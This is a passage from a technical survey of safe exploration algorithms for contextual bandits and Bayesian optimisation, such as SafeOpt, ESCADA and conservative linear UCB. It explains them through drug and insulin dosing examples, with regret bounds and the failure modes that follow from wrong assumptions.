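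3. For each available action, find the highest cost that any model in the cost confidence set predicts for this patient. Drop the action if that cost is above τ.
4. Among the remaining actions, take the one with the highest reward that any model in the reward confidence set predicts.
5. Record the benefit and toxicity that follow, and refit both models before the next patient.

In the linear case, steps 3 and 4 need only two formulas. Let $z$ be a list of numbers that describes the patient and the action together, for instance each test result multiplied by the dose. With fitted weights $\hat\theta$ for reward and $\hat\mu$ for cost, the program computes

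$$\text{best plausible reward}=\langle z,\hat\theta\rangle+\alpha_r\,\beta\sqrt{z^\top A^{-1}z},$$

$$\text{worst plausible cost}=\langle z,\hat\mu\rangle+\alpha_c\,\beta\sqrt{z^\top A^{-1}z}.$$

The square root measures how unfamiliar the case is, as in the rule that Li and colleagues used for news articles. The multipliers $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_c$, both at least 1, set the width of the two confidence sets. Pacchiano and colleagues refine the cost formula slightly by estimating only the part of the cost that the known value $c_0$ does not determine. The worst plausible cost of the safe action is then always $c_0$, so step 3 never removes every option.

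The patient with poor kidneys from the first section has a true expected toxicity of 0.50 at full dose, so with τ still at 0.3, the ideal dose is 0.3/0.50 = 0.60. If the program's early estimate is 0.45 with a margin of 0.30, the worst plausible toxicity at full dose is 0.75, and the largest dose that passes step 3 is 0.3/0.75 = 0.40. After more patients of this kind, the estimate might be 0.52 with a margin of 0.10, which allows a dose of 0.48, and later 0.50 with a margin of 0.02, which allows 0.58. The dose approaches the ideal from below. The patient with healthy kidneys has an expected toxicity of 0.15 at full dose. If the program's estimate is also 0.15, it can give the full dose even with a margin of 0.15.

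The guarantee has a single error probability for the whole run. With δ = 0.05, there is a 95% chance that the cost confidence set contains the true model at every step, and in that case no chosen action has an expected cost above τ. The remaining 5% is a share of runs rather than of patients. In those runs, the set misses the true model at some point, and the theorem does not limit how many patients receive an action with an expected cost above τ.

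### Why optimism about benefit enlarges the safe set

The permitted dose can rise from 0.40 to 0.48 only if the program collects informative data. It does so because it chooses the action with the highest plausible reward among those that pass the cost check. That action tends to be one with little data, usually far from the safe action. Choosing it narrows both its reward and cost intervals, so more actions pass the check next time. A program that judged both reward and cost by their worst plausible values would favour the safe action, for which it has the most data, and might never choose anything else.

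Pessimism about cost complicates the proof of low regret. The usual proof for an upper-confidence rule relies on the best action being among the candidates, so that the action the program chooses has at least as high a plausible reward. With a safety check, the best permitted action may not be a candidate, because its worst plausible cost is still above τ.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, repair the argument by making the reward confidence set much wider than the cost set. With $r_0$ for the reward of the safe action, and rewards between 0 and 1, they use

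$$\alpha_c=1,\qquad \alpha_r=1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}.$$

Suppose the cost limit τ is 0.10, and the safe action has a cost $c_0$ of 0.05 and a reward $r_0$ of 0.4. The best permitted action has a reward of 0.8 and a true cost of 0.10, but its worst plausible cost is 0.30, so the program cannot choose it yet. A mixture of one fifth of this action and four fifths of the safe one has a worst plausible cost of 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, which is within the limit. Its reward is 0.48, 0.32 less than the best action's.

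The compromise is uncertain because a fifth of it is the uncertain action. The formula gives $\alpha_r$ = 25, which is enough to raise the compromise's plausible reward by the missing 0.32. The candidates therefore always include one that looks at least as good as the best permitted action really is, so the usual argument works again. The program never has to compute the compromise, which is used only in the proof. But the wide reward interval makes the program explore more, and the factor of 25 also appears in the regret bound.

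### Mixing with the safe action

Pacchiano and colleagues require every point on the line between the safe action and any other action to be available, a property they call star-convexity. Doses of a single drug can meet this requirement because a compromise between two doses is a dose in between, but there is no such compromise between two unrelated drugs. Treating patients with the first drug also gives no information about the toxicity of the second, so a program that must certify each treatment before using it can never try the second drug.

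One way round this is to apply the limit to the action probabilities instead. Suppose the safe drug has an expected cost of 0.05, the uncertain one costs at most 0.30 according to the data so far, and τ = 0.10. If the program draws the uncertain drug with probability $p$, the limit requires

$$0.30\,p+0.05\,(1-p)\le 0.10,$$

so $p$ can be at most 0.2. One patient in five then receives the uncertain drug and supplies data on it. If these patients do well and the upper bound drops to 0.15, the permitted probability rises to 0.5, and at 0.10 the program may give the drug to everyone.

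The best lottery over a fixed list of treatments can be found by solving a small linear program. Pacchiano and colleagues showed that this lottery never needs more than two treatments when there is one limit, or $m+1$ when there are $m$. Richer sets of actions can make the same optimisation intractable.

As in the earlier coin-toss example, the limit holds for the lottery as a whole but not for the patient who draws the uncertain drug. Four in five patients have an expected cost of 0.05, while the fifth may have one as high as 0.30. If cost is proportional to dose, an intermediate dose one fifth of the way from the safe dose to the uncertain one gives the same average, but every patient's cost is at most 0.10. A clinic that offered the lottery would have to explain to patients that the safety limit does not cover the treatment they end up with.

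Pacchiano and colleagues defend the weaker limit by arguing that certifying every chosen action can be too conservative. This argument is reasonable for app notifications, one of their examples, but much less convincing for a drug with severe side effects.

### How the regret bounds improved

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a setting in which the program observes its loss (the opposite of reward) but never the cost. It can still learn about the cost, because both depend on the same unknown weights $\mu$. An action $x$ has an expected loss of $\mu^\top x$ and a cost of $\mu^\top Bx$, where the program knows the matrix $B$. This may suit a power grid, one of the paper's motivating cases, but in medicine a known formula seldom links toxicity to benefit.

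Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, works in two phases. It uses a known bound on the size of the weights to find a small region of actions that are safe whatever the weights are. In the first phase, it picks actions at random from this region so that its estimates become reasonably accurate in every direction. In the second phase, it uses optimistic-pessimistic selection.

The necessary length of the first phase depends on how far the cost of the best safe action is below the limit. If that margin is known and above zero, the length grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. If the margin is zero or unknown, the phase takes about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and regret grows at that rate. For 10,000 patients, $\sqrt T$ is 100 and $T^{2/3}$ is 464, ignoring constants. In dosing, the margin is usually zero, because whenever the limit is what keeps the dose down, the best permitted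 dose is exactly at the limit, like the dose of 0.60 for the patient with poor kidneys.

Amani and colleagues left open whether the $T^{2/3}$ regret bound could be improved. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) improves it to order $\sqrt T\log T$ in Amani and colleagues' setting, using a modification of its own algorithm. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, had reached the same order for a related problem, in which every chosen action must have an expected reward above a fixed floor. Their algorithm starts from one known safe action and combines it with exploratory ones to gradually enlarge the safe set.

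In most later work, the program observes a noisy cost after each action, which is closer to what clinicians see. The algorithm in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019) uses these observations with Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random. Its regret bound grows as $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the number of weights.

With the same kind of feedback, Pacchiano and colleagues reduced this to $d\sqrt T$ in 2020 for a limit on the lottery. Their method needs a known safe action but no initial phase of random exploration. The 2024 paper gets the same growth for a limit on the chosen action itself, provided the intermediate actions exist. It also proves that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth than $d\sqrt T$. All of these bounds get worse when the slack is small, which a later section examines.

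Pacchiano and colleagues compared their 2024 algorithm with the Thompson-sampling method in two sets of simulations, using the zero action as the safe action. Their algorithm had lower regret in both, though the results were averaged over only ten runs. If the clinic does not know the reward and cost of its safe action, it can first use that action for a while to estimate them.

The safe option may also be a whole policy, such as a hospital's present protocol, whose effect can't be described by a single list of numbers. At first, even this policy may fail the check because its worst plausible cost is too high. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) have the program use the safe policy whenever the uncertainty about its cost exceeds half the slack. They prove that the number of rounds in which this happens grows only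 with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, so the program does not stay with the protocol for long.

*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) accepts small violations and bounds their total, ignoring any excess below a chosen tolerance. In a drug trial, the tolerance could be a fraction of the permitted exposure, and the bound would then limit both the total overexposure and the number of patients who received clearly too much. Unlike a per-decision constraint, the bound does not protect any particular early patient.

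### Models that are not linear

Toxicity is rarely a weighted sum of test results. Pacchiano and colleagues extended the lottery version to general models, with a regret bound that depends on the eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of cases in which, at every step, two models can agree on all the earlier cases and still disagree on the next. In linear models it is close to the number of weights, but in other models it can be very large.

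Suppose patients with exactly one of 1,000 profiles react badly to a drug. A clinic could treat patients with 998 of the profiles without trouble and still not know which of the last two is at risk, even though there are only 1,000 possible models, which is very few for machine learning.

Hu and colleagues give an algorithm, CS-UCCB, whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$ without an eluder-dimension term. It can use any regression method with a known bound on its total squared error over the past data. After each refit, CS-UCCB keeps every cost model whose predictions for past patients are close enough to the fitted ones in total squared difference. It then chooses only among lotteries whose expected cost is at most τ under all the models it has kept.

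From these lotteries, the program chooses the one that maximises the sum of the predicted reward, a bonus for actions that its earlier policies would rarely have chosen for this patient, and a bonus for uncertainty about cost. The second bonus has the same purpose as the wide reward interval in the linear case. To compute the first bonus, the program applies all its stored earlier policies to the new patient's context. For the thousandth patient, it reruns 999 policies but doesn't refit any model.

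The result requires stronger assumptions than the linear algorithms do. Contexts must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The true reward and cost models must belong to classes that the clinic specifies in advance, and the safe action must have the same known cost for everyone. The class of cost models must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two models in the class is also in the class. Linear models with bounded weights satisfy this condition, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not.

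Hu and colleagues show that convexity or some other structure is necessary, because without it even a class with few models can make learning impossibly slow. They also prove that their assumptions keep the eluder dimension of the cost class small. The improvement over the earlier bound is therefore modest for costs (a logarithmic factor in their example) and much larger for rewards, whose models need not be convex.

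| Algorithm | What the limit covers | What the program observes | Main assumptions | Regret in $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Chosen action | Loss only | Linear; loss and cost share the same weights | $T^{2/3}$; $\sqrt T$ with a known margin |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020 | Lottery | Reward and cost | Linear; known safe action | $\sqrt T$ |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2024 | Chosen action | Reward and cost | As above, plus all intermediate actions | $\sqrt T$ |
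| Pacchiano and colleagues, 2024, nonlinear | Lottery | Reward and cost | Small eluder dimension; known safe action | $\sqrt T$ |
| Hu and colleagues | Lottery | Reward and cost | Convex class of cost models; known safe action | $\sqrt T$ |

### Limiting the harm that actually occurs

Every limit in the table applies to an expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead limit the toxicity the patient actually experiences, which must stay at or below τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The difference matters because toxicity in their dose model is $g(a)(\langle x,\mu^*\rangle+\text{noise})$, so a larger dose increases both the average toxicity and its spread.

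They assume that the clinic knows a noise scale κ such that the noise exceeds any positive value $u$ with probability at most $e^{-u^2/2\kappa^2}$. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation κ satisfies this. Toxicity exceeds τ only if the noise exceeds $\tau/g(a)-\langle x,\mu^*\rangle$. If the bound on that probability is at most δ, the dose is acceptable, which gives the sufficient condition

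$$g(a)\Big(\langle x,\mu^*\rangle+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\le\tau.$$

Suppose $g(a)=a$, the mean toxicity at full dose is 0.4, κ = 0.1, τ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The noise term is 0.1 × √(2 ln 20) ≈ 0.245. The largest dose each rule permits is as follows.

| Requirement | Calculation | Largest dose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected toxicity at most 0.3 | 0.3/0.4 | 0.75 |
| Actual toxicity at most 0.3 with probability 95% | 0.3/(0.4 + 0.245) | 0.47 |
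| The same, with a margin of 0.1 for uncertainty about the mean | 0.3/(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.245) | 0.40 |

At a dose of 0.75, the average toxicity equals the limit of 0.3, so with symmetric noise about half of these patients exceed it. A rule based on expected cost permits this. The stricter rule lowers the dose, and therefore the expected benefit, by more than a third.

Part of that loss comes from the bound, not the safety requirement. If the noise is normal, only 0.7% of patients exceed the limit at a dose of 0.47, and a dose of 0.53 would still meet the 5% target. The condition is cautious because it has to cover every noise distribution that satisfies the assumption.

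The 5% also applies to each patient separately, so among 1,000 patients up to 50 may exceed the limit. A clinic that wanted a 95% chance of no violations among 10,000 patients could divide δ by 10,000. In the example, this lowers the dose from 0.47 to 0.34.

The algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, needs no prior data to find a safe starting dose. It relies on a known upper bound on average toxicity at full dose. If that bound is 1, the first patient receives 0.3/(1 + 0.245) = 0.24. After each patient, the program divides the observed benefit and toxicity by $g(a)$, which converts them into noisy estimates for a full dose, and refits both linear models. For the next patient, it computes the worst plausible toxicity at full dose, $\tilde c$, and gives the dose that satisfies

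$$g(a)=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\tau}{\tilde c+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}\Big\}.$$

The method gives no drug if even the best plausible benefit is negative. If the denominator is negative, the limit does not bind and the patient can have the full dose.

Expected benefit in this model keeps rising with the dose, so every patient who gets the drug gets the largest dose that passes the safety check. The benefit model therefore affects only whether a patient gets the drug. Always giving the largest dose that passes would be a poor rule for a drug whose benefit peaks at a moderate dose.

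With probability at least 1 − δ′, where δ′ is the accepted chance that the confidence sets are wrong, regret is at most of order

$$\Big(1+\frac{M}{\tau}\Big)\,\beta_T\,\sqrt{dT\log T}.$$

Here $M$ bounds the average benefit and toxicity at full dose, and $\beta_T$, the width of the confidence sets, grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. Apart from logarithms, the bound is again $d\sqrt T$. It does not depend on δ, because the best policy used for comparison must satisfy the same sufficient condition. The regret therefore excludes the benefit lost by lowering the dose from 0.75 to 0.47. Dragazis and Pacchiano also prove a version for nonlinear models, where the bound depends on the eluder dimension.

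They tested the algorithm on synthetic data with 5 or 10 context variables, over 10,000 decisions and five random seeds. It exceeded the limit in 0.02% of decisions at every threshold τ from 0.1 to 1.0. A rule that limited only the expected cost exceeded the limit in 23.9% of decisions at τ = 0.1 and 13.2% at τ = 1.0. In these simulations the average cost of a full dose could not exceed 1, so the violations at τ = 1.0 came entirely from noise.

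This gap is expected because the second rule is not designed to control noise. Dragazis and Pacchiano do not report how much the stricter rule reduced reward. A clinic would need that figure to choose between the two rules.

A second test used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with electric current as the dose, voltage change as the reward and temperature as the cost. A language model turned the previous five time steps into a list of 2,048 numbers, which served as the context. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated it as the truth when they evaluated the algorithm on the rest. The test shows that the method can run with very large contexts, but not what happens when the linear assumption is false. Neither test involved patients, and the paper leaves clinical evaluation to future work.

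### When the model or the noise bound is wrong

A confidence set contains the true model with high probability only if the true model is in the assumed class. Suppose a clinic's linear model predicts toxicity well for most patients, but toxicity at full dose jumps to 1.0 in the few with kidney impairment above 0.8. For a patient with inflammation 0.8 and kidney impairment 0.9, the linear model predicts a full-dose toxicity of 0.08 + 0.63 = 0.71, but the true value is 1.0.

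Early on, the margin might be 0.29. The worst plausible toxicity is then 1.0 per unit of dose, so a limit of 0.3 on expected toxicity allows the patient a dose of 0.30, which happens to be safe. After thousands of milder cases, the margin might be 0.02. This allows a dose of 0.41, which has an expected toxicity of 0.41 and so exceeds the limit, because the additional data have made the program more confident in a wrong prediction.

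An error in the dose-response curve can do similar damage. Suppose average toxicity grows with the square of the dose, reaching 0.8 at full dose, but the program models it as proportional to the dose. A clinic supplies ample data from a study at a dose of 0.24, where toxicity averages 0.046. The program divides this by 0.24 and estimates a toxicity of 0.19 at full dose instead of 0.8. With the noise term from before, it permits a dose of 0.69, at which the true average toxicity is 0.38. Increasing the dose gradually would reveal the error sooner, but the algorithm has no rule that requires this.

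The noise bound matters just as much. If κ is really 0.2 in the earlier example and not 0.1, 11% of patients exceed the limit at a dose of 0.47, assuming normal noise. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest replacing an unknown κ with a cautious upper estimate, or deriving it from the range of possible outcomes. The second option can make the dose much lower than necessary. If the clinic knows only that toxicity at full dose lies between 0 and 1, a valid κ is 0.5, and the formula allows a dose of only 0.18. Yet every dose up to 0.3 would stay within the limit, because toxicity at a dose of 0.3 is at most 0.3.

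The dose model does not suit yes-or-no events such as a hospital admission. It assumes that halving the dose halves the harm to each patient, but halving the dose of a real drug is more likely to cause the same harm in fewer patients.

CS-UCCB has a partial safeguard against wrong models. If no cost model in the class fits the past data well enough, the program switches permanently to the safe action. But a wrong model that fits most patients, like the one in the kidney example, could pass this test.

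An action's true safety may also change during use, for instance when a hospital changes a drug's formulation. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022), which searches for the best safe action without requiring the actions it tries along the way to be safe, warns that its algorithm can then behave unexpectedly and cause harm. It recommends monitoring many short-term and long-term measures besides the one in the constraint.

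## Exploring outward from a known safe treatment or an existing practice

A linear model fixes the shape of the toxicity curve in advance, and if that shape is wrong, the clinic may overdose patients however much data it collects. Under the weaker assumption that similar doses have similar effects, the clinic can start with a dose it already trusts and move outward in small steps. If it trusts an existing practice, it can also limit how much less patients benefit during its experiments than they would under that practice.

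### Predicting from similar doses

A Gaussian process is a statistical model for unknown curves. Before there are any data, it gives the toxicity of each dose a normal distribution. It also assumes that the toxicities of two doses are correlated, more strongly the closer the doses are. A function called the kernel, $k(a,a')$, sets the strength of this correlation. Each observation shifts the predictions for nearby doses and makes them more certain, but has almost no effect on distant ones.

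Let $m$ be the toxicity expected before any data, $y$ the list of observed toxicities and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The prediction for dose $a$ and its variance are

$$\mu(a)=m+k_a^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(y-m),\qquad s^2(a)=k(a,a)-k_a^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_a,$$

where $k_a$ lists the kernel values between $a$ and each dose already tried, and $K$ contains those between the tried doses themselves.

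Suppose the clinic initially expects a toxicity of 0.3 at every dose, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between two doses is $\exp(-(a-a')^2/2\ell^2)$, with a length scale $\ell$ of 0.2. One patient receives a dose of 0.2 and has a toxicity of 0.10. The model then predicts:

| Dose | Correlation with dose 0.2 | Predicted toxicity | Standard deviation | Prediction plus two standard deviations |
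|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

With τ = 0.3 and a margin of two standard deviations, the data from this one patient are enough to certify a dose of 0.25 but not 0.30. Before the first patient, the last column would have been 0.70 at every dose, so the model could not have certified any, which is why the starting dose has to come from outside knowledge.

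### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm based on this idea, in which safety means that the reward never falls below a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) adds safety measures other than the reward, which suits a clinic that records benefit and toxicity separately.

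SafeOpt begins with a set of actions known to be safe, often a single one. It also needs a limit $L$ on how steeply toxicity can rise with the dose. Let $u(a)$ be the highest plausible toxicity at a safe dose $a$. Another dose $a'$ joins the safe set if

$$u(a)+L\,|a-a'|\le\tau.$$

If $u(0.2)$ is 0.14 and $L$ is 0.8, toxicity can't reach 0.3 before the dose reaches 0.2 + 0.16/0.8 = 0.4. Every dose up to 0.4 is then safe, although nobody has received more than 0.2.

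The program next chooses among the safe doses that could still be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set. A dose could be the best if the upper end of its benefit interval is at least as high as the lower end of every safe dose's benefit interval. It could enlarge the safe set if observing a toxicity at the lower end of its toxicity interval would certify new doses as safe. Of these candidates, SafeOpt picks the one with the widest interval for either benefit or toxicity.

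| Dose | Benefit interval | Toxicity interval | Could be the best safe dose | Could enlarge the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.12 | No | No |
| 0.3 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.14 to 0.22 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.30 | No | Yes, up to 0.575 |

Here SafeOpt gives the next patient a dose of 0.4, because that dose has the widest benefit interval among the candidates. The patient receives a dose that the data already show is worse than 0.3, to provide information about higher doses.

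A simpler alternative to SafeOpt is to apply the upper-confidence rule within the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random curves, with 100 starting points for each. The simpler rule did worse on average because it sometimes did not try unpromising doses at the edge of the safe set, and so never found better ones beyond them. The linear methods for per-decision constraints avoid this problem by using a very wide reward interval, whereas SafeOpt treats expanding the safe set as a separate aim.

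With probability at least 1 − δ, every action SafeOpt tries is safe. After enough rounds, it also finds an action almost as good as the best one it can reach by safe steps from its starting set. It will not find a better action that lies beyond a region of unsafe ones. The guarantee depends on correct assumptions about smoothness and noise.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. The rat data covered 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode settings, and a setting counted as unsafe if it produced too little muscle activity. In both tests, the ordinary upper-confidence rule soon made unsafe choices. For one film viewer, its fourth recommendation scored below the safety threshold. SafeOpt also made unsafe film recommendations, but very rarely. Both tests used recorded data, so no viewer or rat was exposed to the algorithm's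 choices.

### Certifying doses for similar patients

Nothing so far distinguishes one patient from another. Berkenkamp and colleagues add context by multiplying the kernel for actions by a second kernel for contexts:

$$k\big((a,x),(a',x')\big)=k_{\text{action}}(a,a')\;k_{\text{context}}(x,x').$$

Two observations are then strongly correlated only if both the doses and the patients are similar. In the example, if a second patient's context has a correlation of 0.95 with the first patient's, the second patient's highest plausible toxicity at a dose of 0.2 is 0.28. The first patient's result is therefore enough to certify this dose for the second patient too. If the correlation is 0.90, the highest plausible toxicity is 0.33 and the dose remains uncertified.

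Even with unlimited data on patients exactly like the first, the model would not certify the dose for someone whose correlation with the first patient is below about 0.89. For that person, the clinic would need a trusted starting dose or results from someone more similar.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that their safety guarantee holds jointly for all contexts, provided that every context encountered has at least one action already certified as safe. Otherwise the program has to stop and request input from an expert. Their application, a drone flying at different speeds, can meet this condition more easily than a hospital that may admit a patient unlike any before.

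### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The length scale of 0.2 in the example was an assumption, under which a clinic would certify doses up to about 0.28 from the single patient's result. A clinic that assumed 0.4 would certify doses up to about 0.35 from the same result. If toxicity actually passes the limit at 0.32, the clinic using 0.4 could overdose its next patient. It could not detect the error beforehand, because its one result is equally compatible with both length scales.

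A wrong limit $L$ has the same effect. Suppose toxicity stays at 0.12 up to a dose of 0.3, then jumps to 0.5 at a dose of 0.4. With $L$ = 0.8, SafeOpt certifies the 0.4 dose as safe from data at 0.2. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn about wrong values of $L$ and rely on the Gaussian process alone in practice. They also fix the kernel before the experiment, because adjusting it to the incoming data could make the intervals miss the true curve.

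A further problem is the width of the intervals. Sui and colleagues' proof uses a margin of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, with

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta).$$

$B$ limits how sharply the unknown curve can vary, in a sense that depends on the kernel, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ observations can provide about the curve. For the hundredth patient, with δ = 0.05 and $\gamma_t$ as low as 1, the margin exceeds 360 standard deviations, which is useless in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a margin of 2 standard deviations in their drone experiments. They tried 30 settings of one controller and none was unsafe, but the theorem doesn't cover a margin that small.

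Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used such shortcuts and so lost the guarantee. They recommend a newer formula that computes the margin from the data. In the case just described, the formula gives a margin of about three standard deviations plus a term for $B$.

We still have to choose $B$. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), there is no known way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge, and setting it too low has led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves a safety guarantee. But data from safe doses can't by themselves rule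 out a sudden rise at higher doses, so any such method still relies on an assumption about untested doses.

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm doesn't need $B$ for safety, only the limit $L$ and a bound on the noise. A pharmacologist may be able to estimate $L$, which here limits how fast toxicity can rise with the dose, but would probably find $B$ meaningless. For a new drug, though, $L$ may be just as hard to know.

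*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) limits the share of trials that violate the safety constraint instead of trying to avoid every violation. The program widens its intervals after each violation and narrows them slightly after each safe trial. If violations become too frequent, the intervals grow so wide that only the original safe actions remain. The method does not need a correct value of $B$, but it learns from harm that has already happened.

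### Keeping blood sugar in a target range

*ESCADA* (Demirel, Celik and Tekin, 2022) adapts this kind of exploration to mealtime insulin. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar too high and too much can make it dangerously low, so the goal is to reach a target level rather than to find the largest effect or the largest safe dose. The target is 112.5 mg/dL two and a half hours after a meal, with safety limits at 70 and 180. The regret for each dose is the distance between the expected blood sugar and the target.

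*Safe Linear Leveling Bandits* (Demirel, Ozdemir and Tekin, 2021) studied this task with a linear model. ESCADA instead uses a Gaussian process, whose context is the carbohydrate in the meal and the patient's blood sugar beforehand. It finds the doses that keep blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL with high probability. Of these safe doses, it considers those whose confidence intervals contain the target blood sugar and recommends the one with the prediction closest to the target.

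Suppose the model predicts a blood sugar of 160 after 4 units of insulin, with an interval from 142 to 178. For 6 units it predicts 130 (100 to 160), and for 8 units 110 (60 to 160). ESCADA rejects 8 units because blood sugar could fall below 70. It also rejects 4 units because that dose can't plausibly reach the target, so it gives 6. It chooses the safe dose with the most uncertain outcome, to learn from it, only if no safe dose could reach the target. Patients therefore receive purely exploratory doses less often than under SafeOpt.

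The safety theorem assumes a safe starting dose for every patient and meal. The proof of low regret covers only a single repeated meal, and it also requires every dose between the starting dose and the best one to be safe.

Demirel and colleagues tested ESCADA on 30 virtual patients in a widely used diabetes simulator. Each patient had 30 different meals and received 15 recommendations for each. The starting doses came from a dose calculator, a simple formula like those many patients use. In one version of the test, the 15 recommendations for a meal came in a row, while in the other the 30 meals alternated.

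| Method | Average blood sugar (mg/dL) | Above 180 | Below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator | 144.0 | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| ESCADA from untuned calculator, same meal in a row | 122.2 | 1.5% | 0.31% |
| ESCADA from untuned calculator, alternating meals | 116.9 | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Tuned calculator | 123.7 | 0% | 0.21% |
| ESCADA from tuned calculator, same meal in a row | 116.1 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
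| Best upper-confidence variant, alternating meals | 111.0 | 2.2% | 6.5% |

The theorem assumes a safe starting dose, but the untuned calculator sometimes supplied an unsafe one. ESCADA usually recovered, though some patients went out of range first. Alternating the meals helped a great deal because results from one meal also informed the doses for others, even though each meal still had only 15 recommendations.

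ESCADA's improvement over a tuned calculator is much smaller than its improvement over an untuned one. It got closer to the target and caused fewer low readings than the tuned calculator, but slightly more high ones, so the total share of readings out of range was about the same. This may still be a worthwhile trade-off, because low blood sugar is the more immediate danger.

The upper-confidence rule needs a reward to maximise, so Demirel and colleagues tried three formulas that penalise distance from the target. With these formulas, the share of readings below 70 ranged from 6.5% to 29%. The best of the three had an average very close to 112.5 but produced far more low readings than ESCADA.

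A dietitian was also given 20 past results for each of five virtual adults and asked to choose doses for 20 new meals. The dietitian did slightly worse than the calculator, and ESCADA did better than both. This is weak evidence about medical practice, because the test involved only one dietitian and five simulated people, whom the dietitian could not examine. A real patient's response also depends on exercise and illness, which ESCADA's context does not include. ESCADA's proof uses the same constant of 300 in its margin as SafeOpt's, so Fiedler and colleagues' later criticism applies here too.

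### A running floor on total benefit

A clinic that trusts its existing protocol but has no good measure of toxicity can use the floor on total benefit introduced earlier. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for this constraint, conservative linear UCB, which checks each experiment before running it. Methods for stored records, covered later, instead compare a whole new policy with the baseline before anyone uses it.

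For each patient, the algorithm finds the treatment that the ordinary upper-confidence rule would choose. It then asks whether the floor would hold even if all experiments, including this one, had gone as badly as the data allow. Let $E$ be the earlier patients who received an experimental choice and $B$ those who received the baseline treatment. With $z_i$ describing patient $i$ and the treatment given, $z'_t$ the proposed choice, $r_i^b$ the expected baseline benefit and $\mathcal C_t$ the confidence set, the test is

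$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal C_t}\Big\langle\theta,\;\sum_{i\in E}z_i+z'_t\Big\rangle+\sum_{i\in B}r_i^b\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t}r_i^b.$$

If the proposal fails, the patient gets the baseline treatment.

In the earlier example, the baseline benefit is 0.5 and α = 10%, so the floor after 100 patients is 45 units, 5 below the baseline's total. At the start, an experiment might produce no benefit, a loss of 0.5 that would use up the allowance from ten patients. The first nine patients therefore get the baseline. The tenth can receive an experimental treatment, because 9 × 0.5 + 0 = 4.5 is exactly the floor for ten patients.

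If the clinic learned nothing, it could experiment on one patient in ten. But suppose that after 100 patients the clinic can tell from the data that the ten experiments produced at least 3 units in total. The guaranteed total for all 100 patients is then 48, so the clinic can experiment on the next six patients even if each might get no benefit. Once the lowest plausible benefit of a new treatment reaches 0.45, the clinic can give it without using any of the allowance.

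The regret has two parts:

$$R_T\;\le\;R_E+n_T\,\Delta_h.$$

$R_E$ is the ordinary regret on the experimental rounds, which grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. The other term accounts for the loss from caution, where $n_T$ is the number of patients who received the baseline and $\Delta_h$ is the most any of them could have lost by receiving it. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that $n_T$ stays below a constant however long the program runs.

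This is because the uncertainty about the total benefit of $n$ experiments grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, while the allowance grows in proportion to the number of patients. If the uncertainty were $2\sqrt n$ units and the allowance were 0.05 units per patient, the allowance would cover the uncertainty after 1,600 experiments, provided that the experiments did as well as the baseline on average.

The constant bound in the proof can still be very large. With four features, the example's baseline, noise of 0.5, δ = 0.05 and the other parameters set to 1, it allows about 180 million baseline rounds if the baseline may already be optimal. The algorithm did much better in Kazerouni and colleagues' simulations. With 100 actions and the tenth-best as the baseline, its average regret approached the ordinary rule's within 40,000 rounds. Its performance never fell below the floor in the first 1,000 rounds,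 whereas the ordinary rule's often did.

Another version works when the baseline's benefit is unknown. It compares the worst plausible benefit of the experimental treatments with the best plausible benefit of the baseline for the same patients. Regret grows at the same rate, but with a larger constant.

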